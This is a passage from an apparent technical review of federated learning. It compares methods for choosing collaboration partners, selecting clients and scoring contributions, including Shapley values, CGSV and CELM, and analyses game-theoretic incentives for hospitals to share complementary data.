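The benefit also shrank in larger federations. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, FedSaC scored 45.78% with 50 clients, compared with 45.36% for training alone, and 40.75% with 100 clients, compared with 40.62%. In these runs the server mixed the models of only ten randomly chosen clients in each round. Gains were still large when the data was split randomly, where the score with 50 clients rose from 8.63% to 18.81%, but in that case each client had very little data and any partner added more of the same kind.

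The FedSaC experiments also included a dataset of birds, in which four clients held photographs and four held text descriptions. FedSaC beat pFedGraph by 0.5 to 4.6 points in every setting, with larger gains on photographs than on text. Between clients with different kinds of data, however, it left out the overlap term and used the similarity of their final layers to set the weights.

### Similar in one part of the model, different in another

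FedSaC gives each partner a single weight for the whole model. Yu's method, FedGSP, instead divides the model and looks for different partners for each part. Each client holds a piece of a larger graph, such as a network of papers linked by citations, and learns to classify its nodes. Connected nodes usually belong to the same class in some pieces and to different classes in others. FedGSP separates "low-frequency" information, which varies smoothly between neighbours, from "high-frequency" information, which changes sharply. It gives a partner more weight if its low-frequency information is similar to the client's and its high-frequency information is different.

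Yu proves that heterogeneity rises in proportion to the share of complementary pairs and concludes that clients should seek complementary partners as well as similar ones. But Yu defines complementary pairs as pairs with dissimilar data and measures heterogeneity by the distance between clients' models, so the theorem shows little more than that clients with different data tend to have different models, which does not establish that complementary partners help.

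The experiments are more informative, because Yu removed each ingredient in turn. On Cora, a citation dataset, and on Roman-empire, in which neighbours often differ, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Setting | Neither | Complementing only | Sharing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 5 clients | 64.61 | 71.52 | 82.52 | 84.72 |
| Cora, 10 clients | 76.38 | 74.14 | 80.26 | 83.00 |
| Roman-empire, 5 clients | 56.30 | 58.69 | 65.40 | 68.80 |
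| Roman-empire, 10 clients | 63.11 | 65.46 | 65.57 | 67.72 |

Adding complementary information to shared information raised accuracy by 1.6 to 3.4 points in all 12 settings that Yu tested. In six of them, using complementary information alone gave lower accuracy than using neither. Clients seem to need something in common before a partner's differences become useful, as in FedSaC, where the overlap term alone harmed training.

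FedGSP's lead over the other methods was less even. On the five datasets in which neighbours often differ, it beat the next-best method by 3.28 points on average when the clients' pieces did not overlap. With five clients, almost two thirds of its lead came from one dataset, Minesweeper. On the six datasets in which neighbours tend to match, its average lead was 0.07 points when the pieces overlapped.

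FedDAG also looks for both kinds of partner. It first groups similar clients, then lets each group borrow features from groups that are strong where it is weak. To find these complementary groups, it ranks each client's classes from rarest to most common and treats the rare ones as demands and the common ones as supplies. For example, a client with few tuberculosis images and many of healthy lungs demands the first and supplies the second. The server then pairs groups whose demands and supplies match.

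Each group's model has two encoders, the parts of a network that turn an image into features. The group trains one encoder on its own data, and the supplying groups train the other on theirs. The group's final layer uses both sets of features. Pramanik and colleagues checked that the gain did not come just from a larger network by testing a version with two encoders but no borrowing from other groups. It scored 88.79% on CIFAR-10, practically the same as one encoder (88.67%), while borrowing raised the score to 90.76%. On the other three image datasets, the version with borrowing scored 1.1 to 2.5 points higher than the one-encoder version.

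FedDAG's score has a flaw that matters for rare classes. To avoid borrowing from groups with conflicting labels, FedDAG multiplies each class's score by the similarity between the two groups' images of that class. It sets this similarity to zero when only one group has the class, so a group would get no credit for supplying a class that the other lacks. The pseudocode omits this factor, so it is unclear which version produced the results.

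Comparisons of rules for choosing partners usually change several parts of a method at once. *FedHUR* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, changed only the rule for weighting partners and kept the same model, the same information exchanged by clients and the same parameters combined by the server. It compared no rule, similarity, complementarity, a combination of the two, and a direct estimate of whether a partner's information pointed in the direction the client needed. The direct estimate did best. The paper introduced this rule itself, but the result is plausible because similarity and difference are both indirect signs of usefulness.

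### Which clients should train in each round

Other methods select clients for a single round of training a shared model, usually to save communication. A client left out of one round can still take part in the next, so this choice matters less than admission to the federation, but it raises the same question about unusual clients.

Halleryd, Sinaei and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Client Selection for Communication Efficient Federated Learning*, let three of 20 clients, or 15%, train in each round, after two opening rounds with everyone. They used a Dirichlet split at 0.5 and compared three rules. Power-of-Choice draws ten candidates, favouring those with more data, and takes the three with the highest loss. The Fisher rule takes the clients whose records produce the largest gradients. The last rule uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks represent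 the same inputs, and picks the clients whose models are least similar to the shared one. The test accuracies in per cent were:

| Rule | Handwritten digits | Photographs, 50 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 clients | 94.95 | 59.77 |
| Power-of-Choice | 91.76 | 53.22 |
| Fisher | 91.04 | 52.92 |
| CKA, least similar first | 76.41 | 51.84 |

Always choosing the most unusual clients gave the worst results, apparently because the same few were chosen repeatedly and the classes they covered remained unbalanced. Halleryd and colleagues measured how unevenly clients took part with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every client trains equally often. On the digits it averaged 0.59 under CKA and 0.47 under Power-of-Choice.

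On the digits, Power-of-Choice also neglected some clients, almost never selecting them after the first rounds. These clients tended to have few classes; one had five and another had four. Their training loss was low because telling four digits apart is easier than telling ten apart. For the same reason, the rule could neglect a tuberculosis clinic whose X-rays nearly all show the same disease. On the photographs, however, it often chose the three clients with the least data, whose losses were high.

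All three selection rules tested by Halleryd and colleagues cut communication by a factor of 6.46, but even the best lost 3.2 points on digits and 6.6 on photographs compared with full participation. They nevertheless conclude that selecting for diversity saves communication without giving up quality, adding that the gap narrows when half the clients train. They left out random selection, the obvious baseline, saying its results are not reproducible, although averaging over several runs would have solved this problem.

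Balivada and colleagues did include random selection, with three runs per result. On three very skewed splits of CIFAR-10, it scored 67.76%, 58.21% and 54.69%, while Power-of-Choice scored 47.84%, 27.37% and 24.51%. Two other rules, Oort and HiCS-FL, scored within 2.4 points of random selection. Power-of-Choice, the best of the three rules in Halleryd and colleagues' comparison, may therefore be worse than random selection, at least when skew is strong.

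Terraform, Balivada and colleagues' method, did better than random selection on all three splits, scoring 68.23%, 63.23% and 57.10%. Each round starts with a random sample of clients. The server then sorts them by the size of their final-layer updates and trains again with those whose data the model fits least well, repeating this until few clients are left. These repeats give Terraform more training per round than the other methods. In three tests on clothing images, the sample was so small that Terraform could run only one pass, and its scores were identical to those of random selection. Its gains therefore appear to come from the extra passes, and it's hard to say how random selection would have done with the same amount of training. The version that concentrated on the most unusual clients had the lowest accuracy of those tested, which agrees with the CKA result.

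### Combining experts instead of averaging them

The methods so far average clients' parameters or gradients, sometimes for only part of the model. A complementary client can then lose influence because the others outweigh it. *Whom to Trust?* avoids this by having clients share their predictions on a public dataset instead of their parameters. It gives each client's predictions more weight in the regions of the data where that client is competent, so a client's influence can change from one example to the next. This requires a public dataset that resembles the clients' private ones, which may be hard to find for medical images.

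FlexOlmo, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in 2025, applies a similar idea to whole modules. Ai2 first trained a model on public text. Each data owner can then take a copy and train an additional module, or expert, on private text without coordinating with the others. The finished model contains all the experts, and a router sets how much each one contributes for each piece of text. If an owner withdraws, its module can be removed without retraining the rest. Ai2 tested the design using text from different domains as a stand-in for private data, and reported that the combined model outperformed the separate models and other ways of merging them.

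FlexOlmo suggests that much of the harm from different data comes from averaging rather than from the differences themselves. It is less informative about which partner to choose, because Ai2's collections came from different domains and no one tested how much less a second owner with the same kind of text would add. Giving the tuberculosis clinic its own module would solve the problem of its 1.6% weight in FedAvg. The router would still have to recognise which X-rays belong to it, and 500 images are probably too few to train a sizeable module.

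## Do contribution scores recognise the complementary client?

Rules for choosing partners predict how useful a client will be, whereas contribution scores put a number on what each client has added. A federation can use these scores to decide which clients to keep, how much weight to give each model or how to divide a payment. Several common scores rank a complementary client below clients that merely duplicate one another.

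Suppose a model must recognise ten equally common classes. Clients A and B both hold classes 1 to 8, and only client C holds classes 9 and 10. Let a group's performance v be the share of classes that at least one member holds. A and B each reach 0.8 alone, and still 0.8 together. C reaches 0.2 alone and 1 with either of the others. This measure ignores client drift and the number of records, so any disagreement between scores comes from the scoring rules.

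### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

A client's leave-one-out score is the performance of the whole group minus the group's performance without that client. If either A or B leaves, the other still covers classes 1 to 8, so both score 0. C, the complementary client, ranks first with 0.2. But dropping every client that scored 0 would remove both A and B, leaving the federation without eight of its ten classes.

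The Shapley value avoids this by averaging a client's marginal contribution over all n! orders in which the group could have formed:

φₖ = (1/n!) Σ [v(Pₖ ∪ {k}) − v(Pₖ)],

where Pₖ is the set of clients that join before k in a given order. A adds 0.8 if it joins before B and nothing if it joins after, so its value is 0.4, the same as B's. C adds 0.2 in every order. The values add up to the full performance of 1, and C now comes last.

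The two scores can also disagree when no client is redundant. In an example from *Efficient Data Valuation Approximation in Federated Learning* (Wei, Tong and colleagues, 2025), accuracy is 0.10 without any data, and clients 1, 2 and 3 reach 0.50, 0.70 and 0.60 alone. Clients 1 and 2 together reach 0.80, the other two pairs reach 0.90, and all three reach 0.96. The Shapley values are 0.22, 0.32 and 0.32, but the leave-one-out scores are 0.06, 0.06 and 0.16. Client 2 has the best model alone, and client 3 adds the most to the other two. The Shapley value ranks them equal because it counts what a client adds when it joins early as well as when it joins late.

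Wei and colleagues list the properties that have made the Shapley value the usual standard. A client that never changes the result gets zero, and two clients with the same effect get the same value. Values from separate test sets can be added, so we can value each class on its own. In the example, each class is worth 0.1, split equally among the clients that hold it.

If ten clients, rather than two, hold classes 1 to 8, each of them gets 0.8/10 = 0.08, while C still gets 0.2. C ranks last when there are two such clients, ties with them when there are four, and ranks first when there are more than four. Its score stays the same, but the credit for the common classes is divided among more clients.

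The result also depends on the test set. If classes 9 and 10 made up only 2% of the test cases, C's value would be 0.02, compared with 0.49 each for A and B. A Shapley value computed on the three hospitals' own mix of patients would therefore give the tuberculosis clinic almost nothing, even if the model learned the disease well.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because they need a trained model for every possible group of clients, which means 7 models for three clients, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Many approximations save time by training only once. In each round, they combine different subsets of the updates clients have just sent and test the resulting models. This changes what the score measures, which matters for clients with rare data.

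### Scoring by agreement with the group

These methods still need a labelled test set that every client accepts. Xu, Lyu and colleagues proposed the cosine gradient Shapley value (CGSV) in *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning* to avoid needing one. The server scales all client updates to the same length and adds them up. It measures the worth of any group of clients by the cosine of the angle between the group's combined update and the total. Calculating the exact Shapley value of this measure also takes a lot of computation, so CGSV approximates it with the cosine between the client's own update and the total.

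Suppose that learning classes 1 to 8 and learning classes 9 and 10 move the model in perpendicular directions. With A, B and C, the total update is twice as long in the first direction as in the second. The cosine between A's update and this total is 2/√5, or 0.89, and C's is 1/√5, or 0.45. With ten common clients instead of two, C's cosine falls to 1/√101, or 0.10.

| Score | A or B (two common clients) | C | Each of ten common clients | C |
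|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when training alone | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Cosine with the total update | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

As common clients join, C's relative value rises under the Shapley value but falls under the cosine. The exact CGSV also falls, so the approximation isn't the cause. With two common clients, the exact CGSV gives A and B about 0.40 each and C 0.20, like the ordinary Shapley value. With ten, C's exact value is slightly negative, at about −0.02, because adding C to a group of one or two common clients turns the group's update away from the majority's direction. The Shapley formula divides credit according to the performance measure, which here rewards agreement.

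Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of their approximation, but the proof does not cover updates perpendicular to the total. They treat such an update as a sign of low quality. A client with entirely new classes could also produce one.

CGSV also turns the scores into weights for the next round. In the example, C's share of the scores is 20% with two common clients and 1% with ten. A smaller weight moves the total update further from C's direction, which lowers C's cosine again. If the clients' directions stayed fixed, C's weight would shrink towards zero even with only two common clients.

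CGSV works well on unreliable data, the problem that Xu and colleagues emphasise. They gave each of five clients 600 images of handwritten digits and corrupted 20%, 40% and 60% of the labels at three of them. Those three had average cosines of 0.194, 0.088 and 0.043, and the two clean clients had 0.331 and 0.342. CGSV took at most 0.4 times as long as the training, whereas a Shapley score based on test accuracy took up to about 140 times as long.

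Their other tests could not have exposed the problem with a specialist such as C. In the split with unequal numbers of classes, one client held all ten, so no client with fewer classes had one that the rest of the group lacked. They measured fairness as the correlation between clients' accuracy when training alone and their accuracy after collaborating. By that standard C deserves the worst model, because it would recognise only two classes if it trained alone.

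ShapFed, a later method, compares updates class by class. For the part of the final layer that produces each class's score, it computes the cosine between the client's update and the total, then averages over classes. A client can then earn credit for a rare class even if its update doesn't match the total on the common ones. But the total for a rare class still includes every client that lacks it, and local training at those clients pushes the class's score down. If there are enough of them, C's update could point away from the total on the classes that only C has.

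### Mavericks and the timing of scores

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Is Shapley Value fair?*, study "Mavericks", clients that hold almost all the data for one or more classes, either alone or jointly with other Mavericks. They argue that Shapley-based scores undervalue Mavericks early in training. Later the scores rise to about the average, which Huang and colleagues still consider too low for clients with so much data.

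The theoretical part of this argument has a sign problem. Huang and colleagues define a client's influence index as the loss with the client minus the loss without it, so a more helpful client has a lower index. They derive that the loss is higher without a Maverick than without an ordinary client, which gives the Maverick the lower index. They read this as undervaluation, but by their own definition it means the Maverick is more useful.

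Their simulations are better evidence. They used 50 clients, five of which trained in each round, and gave one client, the Maverick, all the examples of one class. On both clothing images and CIFAR-10, the Maverick's Shapley value was below the average of the selected clients early in training. With two or three Mavericks, their values were close to the average almost from the start.

Scoring each round separately probably explains part of this. In an early round, a client with one class returns a model that predicts that class too often, so adding its update may lower accuracy on the other classes. Much later, the shared model can already recognise the class, so leaving the Maverick out for one round lowers accuracy only slightly. A leave-one-out test with full retraining would measure how the model performs if the Maverick never takes part, which per-round scores do not, but it needs one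 more training run per client.

Huang and colleagues call a score fair if a client's share of the credit equals its share of the data. For client k in a given round, fairness is

Uₖ = 1 − |qₖ − rₖ|,

where qₖ is its share of the records and rₖ its share of the total score. Take ten balanced classes, a Maverick with one whole class and 49 other clients that divide the rest equally. When the Maverick trains with four of them, it has about 58% of the round's records. An average score would be 20% of the credit, and U would be 0.62, so the score would count as quite unfair.

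This is hard to accept as a standard. The Maverick holds one class in ten, and in the class-coverage example an exclusive class earns 0.1 of the credit, not 0.58. Like FedAvg's weights, this standard favours a Maverick only if the Maverick is large, and it would give the tuberculosis clinic 1.6% of the credit.

The practical proposal in the paper does not depend on this definition. FedEMD selects clients by comparing class mixes. Its probability of choosing client i in round t is proportional to

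exp(α·gᵢ − t·β·cᵢ),

where gᵢ is the distance between the client's class mix and the mix of all clients, and cᵢ is its distance from the mix of the clients chosen so far. Early on, the first term dominates and favours unusual clients. As t grows, the second term favours clients that resemble the data already used, so Mavericks train less often. Including one in every round hurt accuracy in the long run.

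The table shows how many FedAvg rounds each rule needed to reach 99% of random selection's accuracy, averaged over three runs. The Shapley rule picks clients with probabilities proportional to their scores.

| Dataset | Random | Shapley | FedEMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 72.3 | 51.0 | 40.0 |
| Clothing images | 110.7 | 92.0 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 143.0 | 143.7 | 107.0 |
| STL-10 (few images per client) | 179.7 | 179.0 | 95.0 |

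FedEMD was fastest throughout, but Shapley selection was never noticeably slower than random selection, so the low early scores did less harm than the theory suggests. FedEMD needs every client to report its class mix at the start, which reveals something about the client's data and gives the client a chance to lie.

### Giving more credit for difficult classes

Yang, Jarin and colleagues (2024), in *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning*, compute a separate Shapley value for each class, using accuracy on that class as the measure of performance. A client's score is the weighted sum of these values, and the weight of class c is proportional to

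exp((1 − accuracy on c)/T).

Classes that the model handles badly therefore count more, and the temperature T controls how much more.

Because the Shapley value is additive, the sum differs from the ordinary Shapley value on a balanced validation set only when the classes have different weights. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the current model correctly classifies 90% of cases in classes 1 to 8 and 10% in classes 9 and 10. With a temperature of T = 1, A and B would get 0.32 each and C would get 0.36, so C would move from last place to first. With T = 0.5, C would get 0.55. Once the model had learned all the classes equally well, the scores would return to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Choosing T means deciding how much rare knowledge should count, which can't be settled by measurement.

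Yang and colleagues tested the score in two simulated federations. One had four ordinary clients and a Maverick, all of which trained in every round. Accuracy on handwritten digits rose when the Maverick took part, but the Maverick's average Shapley reward was considerably lower than the other clients'. Weighting by class difficulty made the rewards more even.

The other federation had 48 ordinary clients and two Mavericks, each holding a class that no other client had. Five clients trained per round, and if they were chosen at random, at least one Maverick would train in only about 19% of rounds. The selection method, FedMS, favours clients with high scores and then averages only the subset of updates that gives the best accuracy on the validation set. With one common approximation of the Shapley value, FedMS reached 82.9% accuracy on the digits, while FedAvg and FedEMD both reached 73.8%.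 On CIFAR-10, FedMS reached 64.8%, FedAvg 60.9% and FedEMD 62.7%.

A model that can recognise only eight of ten balanced classes cannot exceed about 80% accuracy, so FedAvg had probably learned little about the Mavericks' digits, while FedMS must have learned something. But FedMS changes both the scores and the choice of updates to average, and Yang and colleagues did not separate the effects of these two changes. They call their rewards fairer mainly because Mavericks receive more, but the formula was designed to give them more.

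### Probing models for what they know

FedMS needs a validation set with labelled examples of every class, including the rare ones. Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues (2026) try to do without one in *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning*. Their method, CELM, tests what a client's model has learned by searching for an artificial image that the model assigns to a given class as strongly as possible.

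1. For each client's model and each class, the server starts from random noise and changes the image over 200 steps to raise the model's score for that class, with a penalty on large pixel values.
2. It subtracts the average score that the previous shared model reaches in the same test and sets negative results to zero. The remainder is the client's evidence for the class.
3. It divides the client's evidence for each class by the total evidence of all clients for that class.
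4. The client's contribution is the average of these shares over all classes.

The server does this in the first 5% of rounds, smooths the results and then fixes the weights. During those early rounds each client keeps its own final layer, because a shared one would soon give every model some information about every class.

CELM would reproduce the Shapley values in the class-coverage example if its evidence were perfect, meaning equal for all clients that hold a class and zero for the rest. A would get half of the credit for eight of the ten classes, or 0.4, and C would get all the credit for the other two, or 0.2. With ten common clients instead of two, each common client would score 0.08 and C would still score 0.2. Step 3 makes the score depend on which other clients hold a class.

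On FedISIC, a set of skin images that comes divided among six clients, CELM inferred the distribution of classes across clients imperfectly, but more accurately than a uniform guess. The Hellinger distance from the true distribution was 0.286 for CELM's estimate and 0.583 for the uniform guess.

Ukaye and colleagues then tested CELM on federations in which some classes were rare outside a Maverick. The accuracies in per cent, with balanced accuracy giving each class equal weight, were:

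| Test | FedAvg | CGSV | ShapFed | CELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, balanced accuracy | 84.79 | 50.74 | 84.87 | 87.32 |
| Clothing, rare classes | 81.76 | 0.00 | 82.02 | 90.77 |
| CIFAR-10, balanced accuracy | 64.75 | 42.12 | 64.14 | 68.60 |
| CIFAR-10, rare classes | 39.95 | 0.00 | 38.16 | 61.21 |

CGSV failed completely on rare classes, as one would expect if the Maverick's weight shrank to almost nothing. ShapFed did no better than FedAvg, which gave all clients the same weight in this comparison. CELM gained 21 points on the rare classes of CIFAR-10 without lowering balanced accuracy. Its advantage was smaller on a character dataset with 47 classes, where it came first in only three of five splits. With identical clients, it was slightly below FedAvg.

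Another test checked whether the scores could pick out free-riders, meaning clients with few classes, all of which other clients held in plenty, rather than clients that sent fake updates. When the only unusual client was a free-rider, CGSV, ShapFed and CELM found it almost every time. The harder case also included a Maverick, which has few classes too. The AUC, here the probability that a free-rider scores lower than another client, was 1.00 for CELM and 0.97 for ShapFed on both datasets. For CGSV it was 0.79 on the clothing images and 0.08 on CIFAR-10, where the free-rider usually outscored the useful clients.

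### Scores that reward breadth

Another way to avoid validation data is to examine how varied a client's update is. Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*, take the matrix M of changes to the final layer, compute MMᵀ and scale its eigenvalues so that they add up to 1. The score is the entropy of these values,

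S = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ.

The entropy is zero if the client's update changes the layer in a single direction and highest if the update spreads evenly over many. Under some assumptions about trained networks, those directions correspond to classes, so the entropy measures how many classes the client has been learning.

In the example, A and B would each score log 8 and C would score log 2, a third as much. Their shares of the total would be 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. With ten common clients, each would get 0.10 and C would get 0.03. An ideal Maverick with one class would score log 1, which is zero. The entropy depends only on the client's own update, so it cannot reflect whether other clients have the same classes.

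Ukaye and colleagues suggest that entropy helps where valuable clients hold minority labels, because it does not reward conformity with the average. This holds for a client with many classes, some of them rare, but not for a specialist with only a few. Their main evidence is the correlation between each client's weight and its accuracy when training alone. SpectralFuse, which combines entropy with ShapFed's score, reached correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 on skewed splits of CIFAR-10. But when the test covers all classes, a client's accuracy when training alone largely reflects how many classes it holds, so a high correlation is weak evidence that the score recognises complementary clients.

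In each round, SpectralFuse also favours whichever of its two signals changes the ranking of clients less. The paper acknowledges that a consistent signal can still be wrong, and in one run the filter came to rely on the less accurate of the two signals.

Better scores did not reliably produce better models. On the most skewed split of CIFAR-10, plain FedAvg reached 67.14%, SpectralFuse 66.18% and ShapFed 58.14%. On FedISIC, weighting by entropy alone raised balanced accuracy from 51.26% to 55.59%. But FedAvg reached 61.25% on the same images in the CELM experiments, which used a different learning rate and number of rounds, so the training settings mattered more than that choice of score.

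### Rare data, noise and pretended rarity

Rewarding disagreement with the majority, to avoid undervaluing complementary clients, can also reward noise. Suppose client D joins A, B and C and sends random numbers. In a network with millions of parameters, a random update is almost perpendicular to any other. The total now has lengths 2, 1 and 1 in three perpendicular directions, so C and D both have a cosine of 0.41 with it. No rule based on these cosines alone can score C higher than D.

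Defences that discard unusual updates to prevent sabotage face the same difficulty. They suppress a hospital with rare cases along with the attackers, because both send unusual updates. *Rewarding the Heroes* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "Hero Penalty".

Their method, HGS-Shapley, separates the two by checking whether an update helps. The server groups clients with similar updates and estimates a Shapley value for each group from the measured fall in loss on a trusted validation set. If ten clients send nearly the same update, they form one group and share its value. Within a group, the server gives more to clients whose updates are larger and better aligned with the direction that lowers the validation loss, and nothing to clients whose updates point the wrong way.

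On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the method detected Heroes with an AUC of 0.988, compared with 0.65 for the best baseline that did not use Shapley values. It detected clients that had flipped diagnoses with an AUC of 0.99. It took under 15 seconds, while a standard sampling estimate of the Shapley value took more than five hours.

The clinic's score depends on the validation set. If the server had no tuberculosis images, the clinic's update would not lower the validation loss, and the clinic could receive nothing. If the server got its tuberculosis images from the clinic, the clinic would be supplying the data used to score it. The reward within a group also grows exponentially with alignment, by a factor of 148 at the paper's settings, so small differences between similar clients can become very large differences in credit, which the Shapley value would not produce.

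Contribution scores computed without validation data are easier to exploit. CELM relies on the strength of a model's class scores, which a client can raise by multiplying its final layer by a constant. If B's evidence became nine times as strong as A's, B's contribution would rise from 0.4 to 0.72 and A's would fall to 0.08, even though neither client's data had changed. Ukaye and colleagues note that badly calibrated models can distort the evidence, and they exclude clients that try to corrupt training.

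A client can also pretend to have a rare class. If nobody held class 10 and ten clients shared classes 1 to 8, one of them could label some ordinary images as class 10. Under CELM, it could score up to 0.1 for that class, more than the 0.08 it scores for its real classes, and no other client would have data to contradict it. FedEMD is vulnerable to a simpler version of this, because it relies on the class mix that clients report. Yang and colleagues concede that attackers could pose as Mavericks and leave the problem to future work.

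Clients can manipulate rewards based on Shapley values even when those values are accurate. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) cites work showing that such rewards can encourage clients to split their data. If A registered as two clients, each with images of classes 1 to 8, three clients would share the credit for those classes. A's total would rise from 0.4 to 0.53 and B's would fall to 0.27, while C would still get 0.2.

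### Changing the training method or the goal

A client's Shapley value also depends on how the server combines models. Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State (2026), in *FEDRANDOM*, ran the same federations with eight aggregation methods and calculated each client's share of the contribution under each. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of a client's share across methods was typically 0.05 or more. That would be a quarter of C's 0.2, and clients could reasonably dispute the choice of any one method.

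The paper's remedy is to train many times, drawing one of five aggregation methods at random in each round, and to average the scores. With 30 runs, the scores varied less than with the eight fixed methods in 303 of 324 scenarios. They were also closer to the true contributions in 275 scenarios, but the paper assumes that a client's true contribution is its share of the data, and its clients differed mainly in how much data they had. The experiment shows that averaging makes scores more stable, but a stable score can still undervalue a complementary client every time. Thirty extra training runs would also be a considerable expense for a group of hospitals.

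A federation may value more than accuracy. Pejo scored clients separately for their effect on accuracy, tolerance to random noise, resistance to deliberately misleading inputs and equal treatment of groups. With 20 clients, the rank correlation between the accuracy score and each of the others was between −0.1 and 0.1 on all three datasets. With four clients, 11 of the 16 correlations fell outside that range, and the strongest was −0.386. Pejo concludes that the qualities are largely independent and that no single metric is enough for dividing rewards.

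Most of the scores varied a lot between runs, and this noise may explain some of the missing correlation. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the two kinds of robustness correlated above 0.5 with each other in the federation of four clients with skewed data. Pejo also excluded the first of ten training rounds, because its large improvement would have dominated the totals. Excluding early rounds particularly affects Mavericks if their scores are lowest at the start.

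A hospital could also be complementary because it treats a group of patients that the others rarely see. Its data might add little to average accuracy but greatly improve the model's performance for that group. Pejo's image experiment could not test this directly, because it created the groups by turning 5% of the images in each class grey and did not give any client a special share of the grey images.

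## Game-theoretic models: who joins and how much data they supply

Contribution scores measure the value of data that clients have already collected. But a hospital that expects others to supply the chest X-rays may label fewer of its own, or not join at all. Researchers use game-theoretic models to study both decisions, usually by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no client can do better by changing only its own.

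In a simplified example, two clients supply w₁ and w₂ records, each pays c for every record it labels, and both receive the shared model. If their data are of the same kind, each might value the model at log(w₁ + w₂). Each then adds records only while 1/(w₁ + w₂) is above c, so together they stop at 1/c records, the number one client would collect alone. If their data are of different kinds, each might value the model at log w₁ + log w₂. Each then adds records until its own count reaches 1/c, whatever the other does, for a total of 2/c. With c = 0.001, the first pair collects 1,000 records and the second pair 2,000.

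When the clients' data differ, one client's collecting no longer leads the other to collect less, but both pairs still collect too little because neither client considers how its records help the other. In each case, the total that would be best for the two clients together is twice what they collect.

### When every record is interchangeable

Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, studied the first case for any number of clients whose records come from one distribution. A client's utility is the accuracy of the model it receives minus the cost of its records. In one example, a model trained on m records has accuracy a − 2√(k/m), where a is the best possible accuracy and k measures the difficulty of the task. With a = 0.95, k = 10 and a cost of 0.0001 per record, a client working alone collects 1,000 records. Its accuracy is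 0.75 and its records cost 0.10, so its utility is 0.65.

Suppose this hospital is one of ten that share everything, and it has the lowest cost per record. The other nine pay twice as much per record, so each would collect 630 alone. The first hospital's 1,000 records already exceed that, so the others collect nothing and the total stays at 1,000. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this always happens when everyone receives the full model, and they call it "catastrophic free-riding". A task too expensive for any single client therefore remains unsolved when clients collaborate.

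Their remedy, accuracy shaping, ties the quality of the model a client receives to how much data the client supplies. For the first 1,000 records, a hospital gets only the model it could have trained itself. After that, each extra record raises its model's accuracy by slightly more than the record costs, until the hospital receives the model trained on the whole pool. If all ten hospitals have the lower cost, each supplies about 2,600 records in equilibrium, which increases the pool to about 26,000 records and accuracy to 0.91. The prospect of a weaker model is enough to make hospitals contribute, so the server never has to hand one out.

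Each hospital's utility is still 0.65, as it was alone. The mechanism is therefore individually rational, meaning no client is worse off for joining, but the whole gain goes to the people who use the model. The mechanism also relies on the server knowing each client's costs and on all records being equally valuable. Karimireddy and colleagues warn that clients with different data may behave quite differently.

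### Incentives to supply different data

Huang, Karimireddy and Jordan (2023), in *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning*, gave clients different data in a linear model, y = θᵀx + noise. Each client can collect only certain inputs x and cares only about predictions on inputs of that kind. If the group holds wᵢ records of input xᵢ, the information matrix is

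M = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

In the earlier regression, where every record lay in direction 1 or direction 2, M has the record counts n₁ and n₂ on its diagonal. The expected squared error of a prediction at x is xᵀM⁻¹x.

Statisticians have several ways to reduce M to one number. The A-criterion sums the variances of the estimated coefficients, much as the earlier regression did. The D-criterion is log det M, which for the two directions equals log n₁ + log n₂, the value function in the illustration above. Huang and colleagues asked when self-interested clients would choose the most informative mix of inputs for a given number of records. If all clients have the same cost per record and receive the full model, the D-criterion is the only one of the five usual criteria that guarantees they will.

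This is because one more record at x raises log det M at the rate xᵀM⁻¹x. If x is among a client's own inputs, the record raises that client's narrower version of the criterion at the same rate, so the client and the group agree on its value. Under the A-criterion, a record can also reduce variances that its owner does not care about, so the owner may value it too little.

Under the D-criterion, clients stop collecting an input x once xᵀM⁻¹x falls to c. Together they collect d/c records, where d is the number of independent directions in the data. Ten clients whose data all lie in the same direction therefore collect no more in total than one client would, while each new independent direction adds 1/c records. The guarantee covers the mix of data but not the amount, and it fails if costs differ between clients.

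A client may supply nothing if another client can replace its data. Suppose client 1 collects x = (1, 0) and client 2 collects x = (0.8, 0), both at cost c per record. A record from client 2 carries 0.64 times as much information as one from client 1. Client 1 stops when its next record would be worth c. At that point, a record from client 2 would be worth only 0.64c, so client 2 never starts. Huang and colleagues prove this for any client whose records can each be matched by a weighted mix of another client's records, with weights that sum to less than one. A client also supplies nothing if it has the same inputs as another client but a higher cost.

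By this reasoning, a fourth general hospital with slightly higher costs than the first three would free-ride completely. The tuberculosis clinic could not free-ride on tuberculosis images, because the other hospitals see the disease in only about one patient in 3,000 and each image costs them far more to find. They would leave the clinic to collect and pay for the images they lack.

### Withholding part of the model

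Huang and colleagues also designed a mechanism to obtain as much information as possible. They first calculate the contributions that maximise log det M while leaving every client at least as well off as it would be alone. A client that falls short of its target then receives a model trained on only a fraction γ of the data, where

γ = exp(−(c/r) × shortfall)

and r is the number of directions the client cares about. With c = 0.01 and r = 2, a client that is 100 records short gets a model based on 61% of the data. The formula sets the loss from the weaker model equal to the money saved, so skimping never pays, and the target is the only equilibrium. The server could approximate the weaker model by returning one from an earlier round of training. It would have to hide the intermediate models, since a client could otherwise keep a better one.

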